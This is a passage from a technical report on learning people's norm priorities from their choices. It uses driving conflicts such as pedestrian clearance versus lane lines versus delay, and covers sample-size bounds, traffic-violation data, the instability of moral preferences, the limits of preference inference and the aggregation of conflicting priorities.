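Here d is the VC dimension and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With d = 13, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, m is about 2,640. The formula covers the least favorable mix of conflicts and the worst learner that fits the data, so real learners may need far fewer conflicts. For strict orders, it is also much looser than the simple count, which gave 282. The VC bound grows in proportion to n, more slowly than the simple count, but with these constants it becomes the smaller of the two only for lists of hundreds of millions of norms.

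Another measure is how many wrong predictions a learner makes in total. Riggle reports a limit of (n² − n)/2 for Recursive Constraint Demotion, which lowers a constraint's rank when it favors the wrong form. For 14 norms, that is 91 mistakes. A learner that always followed the majority of the orders still consistent with the data would make at most 36, because every mistake eliminates at least half of those orders. But it would have to count votes among 87 billion orders. The VC dimension implies that no learner of this kind can guarantee fewer than 13. These limits don't determine how long learning takes, since a driver may go years without meeting the conflict that exposes a mistake.

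### Allowing for mistakes

When people sometimes choose against their own priorities, one decisive choice per pair isn't enough. In the Reasonable Crowd data, the median annotator agreed with about 84% of the labels. Suppose that in a conflict between two neighboring norms, a person follows the true priority 84% of the time, and the observer goes by the majority of m choices. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average is likely to stray, bounds the probability that the majority is wrong:

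exp(−2m · (0.84 − 0.5)²) = exp(−0.2312 · m)

To be 95% sure of all 13 neighboring pairs among 14 rules, the observer needs

13 · exp(−0.2312 · m) ≤ 0.05

which gives m ≥ 24.05. That means 25 choices for each pair, or 325 in total. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious, and an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 11 per pair, or 143 in total.

Both totals depend on favorable assumptions:

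- The observer already knows which norms are neighbors and sees only decisive conflicts between them.
- The person has a fixed strict order.
- Mistakes are independent. If someone answers the same question 25 times in a row, the answers probably aren't.
- The error rate is the same for every pair.

The last assumption is particularly doubtful, because people probably find neighboring norms the hardest to rank. If people followed the true priority only 60% of the time, the same inequality would require 279 choices per pair, or 3,627 in total. In addition, the 84% figure measures agreement with labels derived from the whole group's votes, not how reliably people follow their own priorities.

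Determining an ordering depends on which norms are compared with each other as well as on the number of comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) derives an error bound that shrinks as the sample grows and as the comparisons become better connected. For example, a thousand choices between P and L, and another thousand between D and a comfort norm, would leave the observer unable to rank P against D.

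### Choosing the questions

An observer who can ask questions can choose which conflicts to ask about instead of waiting for them to occur. It can find a strict order by inserting the norms into a list one at a time. To place a new norm among seven that are already in order, the observer first asks about a conflict with the fourth, and then with the middle one of whichever half remains. This takes three questions, whereas the observer might need up to seven if it compared the norms in turn. Ordering 14 norms this way takes at most 41 questions, close to the theoretical minimum of 37.

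Random conflicts are much less efficient. If each of the 91 pairs is equally likely to come up, an observer has to see about 289 conflicts on average before all 13 neighboring pairs have appeared. The next table compares three ways to find or confirm an order of 14 norms. The last column uses Hoeffding's inequality with 84% accuracy and 95% confidence.

| Method | Choices needed without mistakes | Choices needed with mistakes |
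|---|---|---|
| Test the 13 neighboring pairs of a suspected order | 13 | 325 |
| Insert norms one at a time | 41 | 1,230 |
| Test every pair | 91 | 3,003 |

Questions can also involve several norms at once. If one option breaks half of the norms and the other breaks the rest, the person's choice shows which half contains her top norm. The observer can keep halving until she finds that norm, then look for the second. *Learning various classes of models of lexicographic orderings*, by Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, reports that about log₂(n!) questions are both necessary and sufficient to order n norms when the observer can choose any two options to compare.

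For weights, the observer can similarly choose each question so that the answer rules out as many of the remaining weights as possible. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) calls this maximum volume removal, and recommends starting with demonstrations and using questions to refine what they show. The driver's earlier choices put the ratio of w(L) to w(D) between 1 and 2. The observer could ask about a delay of 4.5, where she would cross, and then about 3.75, where she would wait. The ratio must then be between 1.25 and 1.5, and ten such questions would narrow the range to about 0.001. If she makes mistakes, progress slows as the questions approach her true ratio of 4/3, because the two options become almost equally good and her answers become almost random.

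Good questions cannot make up for a much larger set of possible orders. Booth and colleagues also consider people whose ranking of the lower attributes depends on the values of the higher ones. A driver might, for example, rank comfort above delay while she keeps clear of pedestrians, but reverse them once she has no choice except to pass too close. If the order can change like this at every level, the number of questions for n norms becomes

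log₂(n) + 2·log₂(n − 1) + 4·log₂(n − 2) + …

with the multiplier doubling at each level. For 14 norms, this comes to about 12,000 questions, compared with 37 for a single fixed order.

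## Why ordinary behavior contains few informative conflicts

People can usually follow all their norms at once. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) note in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* that in most ordinary situations a car can get its passengers where they are going, protect other road users and obey the traffic code. They describe unavoidable collisions as uncommon in practice. Thirteen well-chosen conflicts can confirm a strict order of 14 rules, but an observer who only records everyday driving may wait years for some of those conflicts.

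### How often drivers break formalized rules

Several groups have turned traffic rules into formulas or thresholds and checked them against recordings of real traffic. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger et al.) checks more than 2,500 vehicles, and *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) does the same at two German intersections. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) uses linear temporal logic to study merging traffic in Germany and China. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi et al., 2024) applies fixed thresholds to four large datasets. *SinD 2.0* (Li, Fu et al., 2026) uses 22.8 hours of drone footage from six Chinese intersections.

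| Source | Recordings | What drivers did | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues | German highways | Followed too closely | 37.1% of vehicles |
| | | Exceeded the speed limit | 22.1% of vehicles |
| | | Braked hard without need | 5.1% of vehicles |
| Maierhofer and colleagues | German intersections | Broke the stop-sign rule | About 10% of vehicles |
| Esterle and colleagues | German merging traffic | Followed too closely | About 8% of the time |
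| Li and colleagues | Chinese intersections | Crossed a solid line before the stop line | 52.9% at the worst site |
| | | Ran a red light | 18.1% at the worst site |
| Kurenkov and colleagues | Four large datasets | Crossed a solid line | 0.04–1.76% of road users |
| | | Came within 1.5 m of a pedestrian at a crossing | 0–0.12% of road users |

Drivers often break minor rules and rarely break serious ones, and some rules never come up. In the highway recordings, every vehicle obeyed the rules against stopping and reversing and the rule about leaving room for an emergency lane in a traffic jam, but only because the relevant situations never occurred.

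The rates also depend on how researchers define a violation. The formula for a safe highway distance uses a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which gives about 11 meters for two cars traveling at 30 meters per second. The one-second reaction time that Esterle and colleagues use gives 32 meters. The stop-sign rule requires a car to stand still for three seconds, and many of the drivers who broke it rolled through slowly or stopped just past the line.

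The choice of denominator matters just as much. Kurenkov and colleagues found that at most 0.04% of all road users passed too close to a cyclist. But in three of the four datasets, at least a quarter of the recorded sideways distances to cyclists were under 1.5 meters, the legal minimum for overtaking them in German towns. Road users in these data are rarely near a cyclist, but when they are, they may leave too little room fairly often.

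Rare violations are also the easiest to confuse with measurement errors. One of the four datasets contains cars that appear to travel at almost 100 meters per second. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) traced a small rise in extreme distance violations in recordings from the self-driving car company Waymo to errors such as overlapping vehicle detections. If tracking errors wrongly placed one road user in 2,000 (0.05%) too close to a pedestrian, they would account for most of the 0.07% in one of Kurenkov's samples.

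Counts of near-misses don't measure norm conflicts, because a driver in a near-miss may still be able to comply with every rule. Li and colleagues call an interaction safety-critical if two road users are less than three seconds from colliding or cross the same spot less than three seconds apart. About 40% of the interactions they analyzed meet this definition, or roughly 1,450 an hour. But a car traveling at 10 meters per second and braking at 6 meters per second squared stops in under two seconds, so the driver may have time to stop. A stricter criterion, a time to collision of less than two seconds, flags at most 0.42% of road users in Kurenkov's datasets.

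### Forced violations and violations of convenience

A violation is forced if every available option breaks some rule. It is a violation of convenience if the driver could have obeyed all the rules by accepting some delay or discomfort. *ScenicRules* gives a real example of each from automated cars. A Waymo swerved out of its lane because a scooter rider had fallen in front of it, and a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. If the observer's list has no rule about comfort, the observer will wrongly lower the estimated weight of staying on the correct side of the road after seeing the Tesla's detour.

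American law draws a similar distinction. According to D'Amato and colleagues, courts have accepted as a defense for speeding that the driver was avoiding harm to a person, but not that drivers routinely speed.

Most violations in the recordings are probably violations of convenience. On the German highways, 63.4% of vehicles broke at least one rule, and the rates for individual rules add up to 65.3%. So at most 1.8% of vehicles broke more than one, and hardly anyone both tailgated and sped. A driver who follows too closely can usually drop back, and a driver who speeds can slow down. But the published rates don't show whether a compliant option existed in each case. Bogdoll and colleagues distinguish a driver's overall compliance from departures caused by a particular situation, but measure only overall compliance.

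Violations committed for convenience are still informative if the list of norms includes delay. For example, the driver with weights of 10 for clearance (P), 2 for the line (L) and 1.5 for delay (D) crosses the line by 3 units if waiting would delay her by more than 4 units, and gives up a unit of clearance if the delay would exceed about 6.7. An observer who finds both limits can work out that P weighs five times as much as L without ever seeing the two conflict, because she trades each of them against delay.

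This only works if the driver uses weights and sometimes gives up both norms to save time, but people rarely endanger a pedestrian to save a few seconds.

### Avoiding conflicts before they arise

Many traffic rules prevent conflicts between other rules. A driver who leaves enough distance doesn't have to choose between hitting the car ahead and swerving out of her lane. The speed rule that Maierhofer and colleagues formalized also requires drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see.

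A driver who avoids a conflict reveals something about her priorities, but often not what the observer wants to know. Suppose she sees the obstacle from far away. If she slows down a little, she incurs one unit of delay, with a penalty of 1.5, but the pedestrian will have left by the time she arrives and she can pass without breaking P or L. If she keeps her speed and the pedestrian is still there, her best option is to cross the line, with a penalty of 6. She therefore slows down if the probability of finding the pedestrian there at her current speed is above 25%.

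A second driver might have weights of 6 for P, 10/3 for L and 1.5 for D. Her penalties at the obstacle would be 9 for waiting, 10 for crossing and 6 for squeezing past. She would squeeze past the pedestrian, but because her lowest penalty is also 6, she slows down under the same conditions as the first driver. As long as both drivers avoid the conflict, an observer cannot tell which of them would crowd the pedestrian.

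### The wait for a rare conflict

Suppose each of the 13 neighboring pairs in an order of 14 rules is equally likely to come up in the next informative conflict. When k pairs are still missing, the next new one takes 13/k conflicts on average, so seeing all of them takes

13 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/13) ≈ 41 conflicts

If one pair is a hundred times rarer than each of the others, it makes up one conflict in 1,201. The expected total rises to about 1,202 conflicts, almost all of them seen while waiting for that pair. For a driver who meets one informative conflict a week, the wait grows from about nine months to 23 years. To be 95% sure of seeing the rare pair once, the observer needs about 3,600 conflicts, or 69 years.

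Because people make mistakes, seeing one choice between a pair of norms isn't enough. Under the earlier assumption that people follow their true priority 84% of the time, the observer needs to see 11 choices for each pair, which takes about 13,200 conflicts for the rare pair. Recording a thousand drivers would shorten the wait to a few months, but only if they all rank the norms in the same order.

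The pairs of norms that conflict least often are likely to be at the top of the priority order, where mistakes do the most harm. If only one of 1,201 conflicts involves such a pair, an inferred order that reverses only that pair still predicts the other 1,200 correctly. It could pass an ordinary accuracy test and still rank hitting a vehicle as worse than hitting a pedestrian.

Rebalancing the data doesn't solve this, because it can't add a kind of conflict that nobody recorded. In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, Gressenbuch and Althoff trained neural networks to predict violations on German highways. They kept all the examples with violations and discarded enough of the others to bring violations up to 40% of the training data, which helps a network learn what precedes a violation.

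Resampling would also distort inferred weights. If drivers break a rule in 5% of cases, the noisy-choice rule gives a difference in utility between keeping and breaking it of ln(95/5) ≈ 2.9. If resampling raises the share of violations to 40%, the difference shrinks to ln(60/40) ≈ 0.4. Anyone who infers weights from such a sample has to correct for the resampling.

### Who ends up in a dilemma

Drivers who face grave conflicts are not a random sample of all drivers. In Germany in 2019, following too closely caused 16.1% of car accidents and inappropriate speed caused 10.8%, according to figures that Maierhofer and colleagues cite. Many of these drivers had broken a rule before they faced a conflict.

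A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 10% of drivers are careless and get into forced conflicts 20 times as often as everyone else. In such a conflict, careless drivers squeeze past the pedestrian 60% of the time and careful ones 10%. If every driver faced the conflict once, 15% would squeeze past. But careless drivers account for 69% of actual conflicts, so drivers squeeze past in 44% of recorded conflicts. A similar bias can arise within one person's record if most of her conflicts occur when she is tired or late.

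In an emergency, behavior may not reflect priorities. If a pedestrian steps out 15 meters ahead of a car traveling at 14 meters per second, a driver who takes one second to react has one meter left when she starts to brake. If she swerves toward oncoming traffic, she may not have compared the two dangers, or even noticed the other cars. Kurenkov and colleagues cite a classification of driver errors into recognition, decision and reaction errors, the first two of which cause most accidents. If a driver hits a pedestrian she never saw, that is a recognition error, and it doesn't show that she ranked anything above the pedestrian's safety.

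### Constructing conflicts

Researchers can construct conflicts instead of waiting for them to occur. For the Reasonable Crowd dataset, Helou and colleagues built some traffic scenarios by hand and selected others from a traffic simulator's output, looking for trade-offs between rules. Only about 4% of the drives they created break no rule, compared with 36.6% on the German highways, although the two studies use different rules. Even so, collisions and violations of pedestrian clearance were much less common than violations of lane keeping and vehicle clearance. Researchers who want to rank the serious rules have to deliberately add cases where those rules are broken.

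Simulated videos give annotators time to think, so their votes are not reflexes. But the choices they vote for can't delay or injure them, so the votes are better evidence of what people consider reasonable than of what they would do behind the wheel.

Rebuilding scenarios from collision reports makes the conflicts resemble real ones. *ScenicRules* used a language model to help turn such reports into short programs. Each program can generate many versions of a scene with different speeds and distances, so a researcher could look for the values at which people's choices change. *ScenicRules* built these scenes to test driving software, however, and hasn't used them to learn people's priorities. Collision reports are also subject to the selection effect, since they leave out every conflict that a driver resolved without a crash.

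In a driving simulator, people have to act for themselves and under time pressure. Cho and Oh learned their limits on rule-breaking from simulated driving, but Bogdoll and colleagues object that such data don't show actual human behavior. Bogdoll and colleagues recorded real driving, but their recordings cover only following distance and speed, and drivers can usually obey those rules by slowing down. A useful check would be to compare how the same people weigh crossing a lane line against being delayed, both in a simulator and on the road. If the results agreed, that would support using simulators to study mild conflicts. Applying simulator results to grave conflicts would still be an extrapolation, because participants know that nobody can get hurt.

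Hypothetical questions can cover any conflict, however rare. The best-known example is MIT's Moral Machine, which asked people to choose between crashes that kill different characters. D'Amato and colleagues object that cars cannot identify people in such detail or predict the outcome of a collision several seconds ahead. They also point out that American participants preferred victims who were elderly, obese or had criminal records, which makes the answers a doubtful guide to ethics. Choices between victims also don't show how people rank driving norms such as clearance and lane keeping, and people may not act as they say they would.

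D'Amato and colleagues would settle such cases by law, without studying anyone's choices. Their automated car must first maintain its duty of care to all road users, then avoid harm, and then follow the traffic code. Engineers can use this order, but it isn't evidence of how people rank these duties.

Everyday, low-stakes dilemmas are a more promising source. On a narrow road with a solid center line, a driver behind a cyclist can wait, cross the line or squeeze past, just like the driver behind the obstacle. German law forbids both crossing the line and passing too close. Such a situation is real, and the driver has time to think. Recordings like those in Kurenkov's study include the distances to cyclists and to solid lines, so researchers could search them for cases where the two rules conflict.

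Merging traffic is another example. Esterle and colleagues point out that German law gives traffic on the main road the right of way but also requires drivers to take turns when a lane ends, and does not specify which rule prevails. An observer could learn from many such merges which rule drivers treat as stronger.

Priorities learned from mild conflicts may not carry over to grave ones. Suppose an observer watches a driver pass cyclists and pedestrians with slightly too little room, and correctly infers weights of 10 per meter of lost clearance and 1.5 per unit of delay. The required clearance is 1.5 meters, so touching a pedestrian would carry a penalty of 15. If she cannot steer around a pedestrian, these weights imply that she would hit the pedestrian to avoid any delay longer than 10 units. She almost certainly wouldn't, because a collision breaks a different norm, whose weight the observer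 cannot infer from near passes.

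## When one person's choices do not fit one ordering

Suppose a driver crosses the line on Monday to avoid a delay, but on Tuesday waits through the same delay behind the same obstacle. Unless she is indifferent between crossing and waiting, no fixed ranking of her norms predicts both choices. She may have made a mistake on one of the days. Her priorities may depend on something that differed between the days, or they may have changed overnight. Or the observer may have left out a norm or set a threshold badly, so that two different conflicts look the same.

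| Explanation | If the same conflict recurs | What predicts the odd answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Answers vary in no particular order | Only how close the options are |
| Context | Answers agree while the relevant feature stays the same | A feature of the situation |
| Drift | Early answers agree with each other, and so do late ones | The date |
| Missing norm or wrong threshold | Answers agree if the conflict really is the same | Whether the missing norm applies, or the size of the violation |

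The sequence of choices matters as well as the totals. If a driver crosses five times and waits five times in random order, the probability that all the crossings come first or all come last is 2/252, or 0.8%. Such a sequence would suggest drift, unless something else changed halfway through, like a new job that made her hurry. An observer who controls the conflicts can avoid this confusion by shuffling their order.

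### A cycle that disappears

Choices form a cycle when a person keeps P (clearance) over L (the line), L over D (delay), and D over P. One cycle is weak evidence against a fixed order. If a driver has the order P, L, D and follows it 84% of the time, as in the earlier examples, and chooses once between each pair of norms, the three choices will form a cycle about 13% of the time.

Now suppose she faces each conflict ten times, with the violations always the same size.

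| Options | What she does | Norm she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the line or squeeze past | Crosses 9 times | P over L |
| Cross the line or wait | Waits 9 times | L over D |
| Squeeze past or wait | Squeezes past 9 times | D over P |

Every strict order gets at least 11 of the 30 choices wrong, and three orders get exactly 11 wrong. Weights with noise do no better. The best-fitting weights give all three options the same penalty, so they predict even odds for every choice.

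The observer then checks the recordings and finds that the pedestrians included a child in every instance of the first conflict but were all adults in the third. If the driver's order is P, L, D when a child is present and L, D, P otherwise, only three of the 30 choices are errors. Both orders rank L above D and differ only in where they place P.

The observer has so far fitted this explanation only to choices she had already seen. If the first conflict took place in March and the third in June, drift explains the choices equally well, with P falling from first place to last in the spring. The two explanations predict different choices in a conflict the driver has not yet faced, in which a child is present and a crash barrier leaves her only the options of squeezing past and waiting. She will wait if context explains the cycle, but if her priorities drifted, she will squeeze past in June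 even with the child there.

The observer could also replace P with two norms, clearance from children and clearance from adults, and give the driver one fixed order: children, L, D, adults. This predicts the same choices as the context-dependent order, so in this case "context" and "a missing norm" describe the same model.

The observer may instead have the wrong threshold. The driver may think the gap is wide enough for adults, so squeezing past them doesn't break any of her norms. The observer can test this by offering her two ways past that differ only in clearance. If she ranks P last, she will still take the wider one, because P breaks the tie. If she thinks both gaps are wide enough, she will have no preference.

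### How often people contradict themselves

Most of the evidence comes from medical and life-or-death dilemmas, not driving. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which recurred in every session with the patients and their features rearranged. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) ran a similar study with many more people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (*How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, 2022) used six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five.

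| Study | People analyzed | Timing | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, first study | 19 | Up to 10 sessions in two weeks | 10% on the one pair that clearly divided participants |
| Boerstler and colleagues, second study | 52 | Up to 10 sessions in two weeks | 12–14% on divisive pairs, 1% or less on easy ones |
| Keswani and colleagues | 404 | 3–5 sessions in up to two weeks | 6–20%, depending on the pair |
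| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | 288 | Twice, 6–8 days apart | 14% on average, 8–20% depending on the dilemma |

The last column mixes two measures. The kidney studies report how often people gave the less common of their own two answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report how often people switched sides between two occasions. Someone who gives her less common answer 14% of the time will switch sides between two occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86), so the kidney choices were less stable than the similar percentages suggest.

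Much of this instability looks like random error in close calls. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's choices and found that answers to the divisive pairs were more stable when the two patients' weighted scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, because people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. The unusual answers weren't mostly misclicks either. When people had to confirm each choice in the second study, they went back less than 2% of the time.

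Close calls may not explain every switch. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants answered on a seven-point scale with "Neither" in the middle, and those who switched sides moved 3.6 points on average. Many of them therefore went from a fairly clear opinion to a fairly clear opposite one.

### Wavering or drifting?

If people had changed their minds for good reasons, the changes should have lasted. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 participants back for a third round. People who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of switching again, which suggests they were wavering. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their minds, and they accounted for about a fifth of the switches.

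Boerstler and colleagues looked for drift by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people. Boerstler and colleagues also simulated participants who followed a strict order without mistakes, and models from two sessions of the same simulated participant agreed 88.6% of the time. The researchers treat the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that people change how they decide.

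The simulated participants show that 60 choices are too few to determine a model, which could account for more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions. The rest may not be drift in priorities either, because someone with fixed priorities who makes occasional errors would also produce a different model each time. A fairer comparison would give the simulated participants a realistic error rate.

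The larger kidney study has better evidence of drift. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. Random error at a constant rate wouldn't produce this pattern, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Keswani and colleagues also identified 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable. In three of four tests, these people's models predicted later choices less accurately as time went on, though growing fatigue could have the same effect. The researchers report that the importance these people gave to each feature shifted strongly over the sessions. However, their measure adds up the squared changes from one session to the next, so it cannot fall, and noise alone would make it rise.

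Other participants came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out what they really thought. As Keswani and colleagues point out, a designer would want to ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, but can't tell from the choices alone which kind it is.

Interviews can supply some of the reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 people explained their kidney decisions aloud, and their comments included a counterpart to every explanation in the first table.

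- Ten used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. Some, for example, cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many.
- Two counted dependents only if the children or the patient were young, which makes the priority depend on context.
- Four changed their opinion about whether a feature mattered while they were explaining it.
- Four wanted more information about the patients. If such people imagine different details each time, their answers will look random even though each one follows from what they imagined.

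None of these studies lasted more than a few weeks, so they can't rule out slower drift. They also had members of the public judge imaginary cases.

### Models that allow contradictions

The simplest remedy is a noise parameter, either one for the whole model or one for each level, as in the soft lexicographic model of Hüyük and colleagues. However, a noise parameter can treat any contradiction as random error, even one that has a cause. In the cycle example, it would describe a driver who is careful around children as choosing at random.

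The observer can also find the strict order that contradicts the fewest choices and check which conflicts the contradictions come from. Random errors should be spread across the conflicts. In the cycle example, nine of the 11 errors come from a single conflict, so the observer can look there for a missing feature.

In a lexicographic tree, the kind of conditional order that Booth and colleagues study, the order of the lower attributes can depend on the values of the higher ones, so the ranking can vary with context. For the driver, the top attribute could be whether a child is present. Her two options always tie on this attribute because her choice doesn't affect it. She then compares them in the order P, L, D or L, D, P, depending on whether a child is present.

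*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar structure with scores. Its model first transforms each feature, for example by applying a threshold, and the transformation can depend on another feature. The model then adds up the results and applies the noisy-choice rule. In the model fitted to one participant in the kidney data, the extra years a patient would live mattered only if the patient had no dependents.

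A model can also allow the answer "undecided" whenever the difference in penalty is small. With weights of 10, 2 and 1.5, the driver's penalty is 6 for crossing the line and 1.5 per unit of delay for waiting. If she is undecided when the penalties differ by less than 1, this covers delays between about 3.3 and 4.7. An observer who forces her to choose at those delays will record contradictions, although her priorities never change. Boerstler and colleagues recommend modeling indifference for this reason. They add that even if the person choosing is indifferent, the patients affected by the choice are not.

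When people state their norms in words, the wording and timing can help distinguish exceptions from changes of mind. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) give the example of Karli, who forbids an AI agent from sharing her medical records and later lets it tell her husband about her prescriptions. Their system treats the later, narrower statement as an exception. If she instead requires the agent to tell her children about her health and later forbids it from sharing any medical records, the system treats the broad ban as replacing the earlier instruction. That may be wrong if she forgot to mention the children again.

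### The cost of flexibility

With enough context features, a model can fit any behavior. Ten yes/no features define 1,024 contexts, so in a few dozen trips hardly any two will share a context. If each context has its own ordering, the model can fit every choice, but a choice in one context doesn't help it predict choices in others.

Even one feature is risky if the observer picks it from many. Suppose a driver tosses a coin to decide on each of ten trips, and the observer records 20 yes/no features that have nothing to do with her choices. There is a 90% chance that at least one feature matches her choices, or their opposites, on eight or more trips. An order that depended on this feature would be at least 80% accurate on those trips and 50% accurate on new ones.

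As with the separate orders in *ScenicRules*, the remedy is to test each model on new choices. The test for a context feature should include new combinations, such as the child and the crash barrier, and the test for drift should use choices from later dates. Cousins and colleagues allowed one context feature per person and tested their models on held-out choices from 15 and 40 of Boerstler and colleagues' participants.

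| Model | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed features with one context feature | 90% | 90% |
| Logistic regression (fixed weights) | 90% | 89% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% |

People describe context-dependent rules in interviews, but allowing for such rules hardly improved the predictions, and the flexible general-purpose models did worse than fixed weights. Context may still matter in rare cases that barely affect average accuracy. The main advantage of Cousins and colleagues' model is that a person can read the rules it finds and say whether they are right.

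Choosing questions carefully doesn't avoid the problem, because the most informative questions are close calls. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that anyone using this approach should first consider how much the answers are likely to vary.

### Can behavior separate errors from priorities?

Every test so far assumes something about what errors look like. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that without such an assumption, an observer can learn nothing from a person's behavior about what she wants. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all her biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward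 function, even if only by ignoring the reward.

Suppose a driver always crosses the line at the obstacle. At least four accounts fit:

- She ranks her norms P, D, L and acts accordingly.
- She ranks them P, L, D, but impatience at the wheel always makes the delay seem worse to her than it is.
- She has no priorities and crosses out of habit.
- She wants to break her norms as badly as possible, but always picks the option she wants least.

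Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because the argument already grants the observer perfect knowledge of what she would do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest account does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A planner that copies the policy, paired with a reward of zero, takes barely more code than the policy itself, and no account can be much shorter than that. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner turns a sensible account into its perverse opposite with little extra code. They prove these results for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that a realistic account needs more code, because it has to specify which biases the person has and how strong they are. In support, they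 point out, for example, that cultures differ in what they consider rational.

They propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They note that people often agree about what someone else wants, so people must already share such assumptions. Methods for inferring norm priorities rely on several of them. A fixed list of norms with non-negative weights excludes the driver who wants to break them. The noisy-choice rule assumes that better options are always more likely to be chosen, which also excludes the impatient driver. If she is in fact impatient, the observer will conclude that she ranks D above L, and seeing more trips will make the observer more certain.

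A more ambitious answer is to model particular biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite two methods. Evans and colleagues infer preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning, while another method starts from noisy choice and adjusts the planner to fit systematic mistakes. Both still depend on assumptions about which mistakes are plausible. A third idea is to treat apparent biases as the best use of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely hard in practice and that humans have goals other than reproductive success.

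Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The steps of her reasoning would show which motive led her to call, if the observer knew what each step meant. Asking her is a weaker test, because her answer is also behavior, and it helps only if the observer assumes that it is honest and accurate. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes how people describe their values.

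The objection shows that inference needs assumptions, but some assumptions are much safer than others. An observer can safely assume that drivers don't want the opposite of everything they do. Assuming that they judge gaps correctly is riskier, but the observer can check this separately, for example by asking a driver to estimate the width of gaps while parked. If she consistently underestimates them by half a meter, the observer can recalculate her options as they appeared to her, and then infer how much she cares about clearance.

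## Combining the priorities of people who disagree

The pooled choices of several people can look inconsistent even if each person follows a fixed order of priorities without mistakes. Suppose three drivers meet the obstacle. The first ranks clearance (P) first, then delay (D), then the line (L), and crosses the line. The second ranks them D, L, P and squeezes past. The third ranks them L, P, D and waits.

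| Conflict | First driver keeps | Second driver keeps | Third driver keeps | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P against D | P | D | P | P over D |
| D against L | D | D | L | D over L |
| L against P | P | L | L | L over P |

The majority's priorities form a cycle, so a car has no stable choice. Two drivers would rather it squeezed past than crossed, two would rather it waited than squeezed past, and two would rather it crossed than waited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) credits the Marquis de Condorcet with discovering such cycles in 1785.

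An observer who doesn't know who made which choice sees each option equally often and fits equal penalties to all three, as if one driver were choosing at random. Hüyük and colleagues say the randomness in their model can represent either one inconsistent person or a population that disagrees. Recording who made each choice would distinguish these cases.

### Averaging two people's weights

Ana and Ben have different weights for the three norms. The last three columns show the penalty for each option.

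| | w(P) | w(L) | w(D) | Squeeze past | Cross | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 6 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Ana crosses and Ben waits, but a car with their average weights squeezes past the pedestrian, which neither of them would do. Squeezing past could still be a reasonable compromise, since it is the second-best option for both. It has the lowest total penalty if a penalty of 6 means the same thing for Ana as for Ben.

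Suppose an observer infers how Ana and another person weight the same norms, then averages their weights. If both people always pick their best option, their choices can't show whether their weights are on the same scale. Multiplying all of Ana's weights by ten changes none of her choices, but it pulls the average toward her priorities. The observer could set one norm's weight to 1 for everyone and rescale the others, but the result would then depend on which norm the observer picks.

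| Norm set to 1 | Average penalty, squeeze past | Cross | Wait | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | Squeezes past |
| L | 3.75 | 3 | 6.38 | Crosses |
| D | 7.5 | 12.75 | 6 | Waits |

All three rows describe the same two people. Under the noisy-choice rule, more consistent people get larger weights, so they have more influence on the average.

### Finding one order for everyone

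Suppose three drivers rank the norms P, L, D and two rank them L, D, P. Each driver votes for the higher-ranked norm in each pair. P gets 6 votes (3 over L and 3 over D), L gets 7 and D gets 2.

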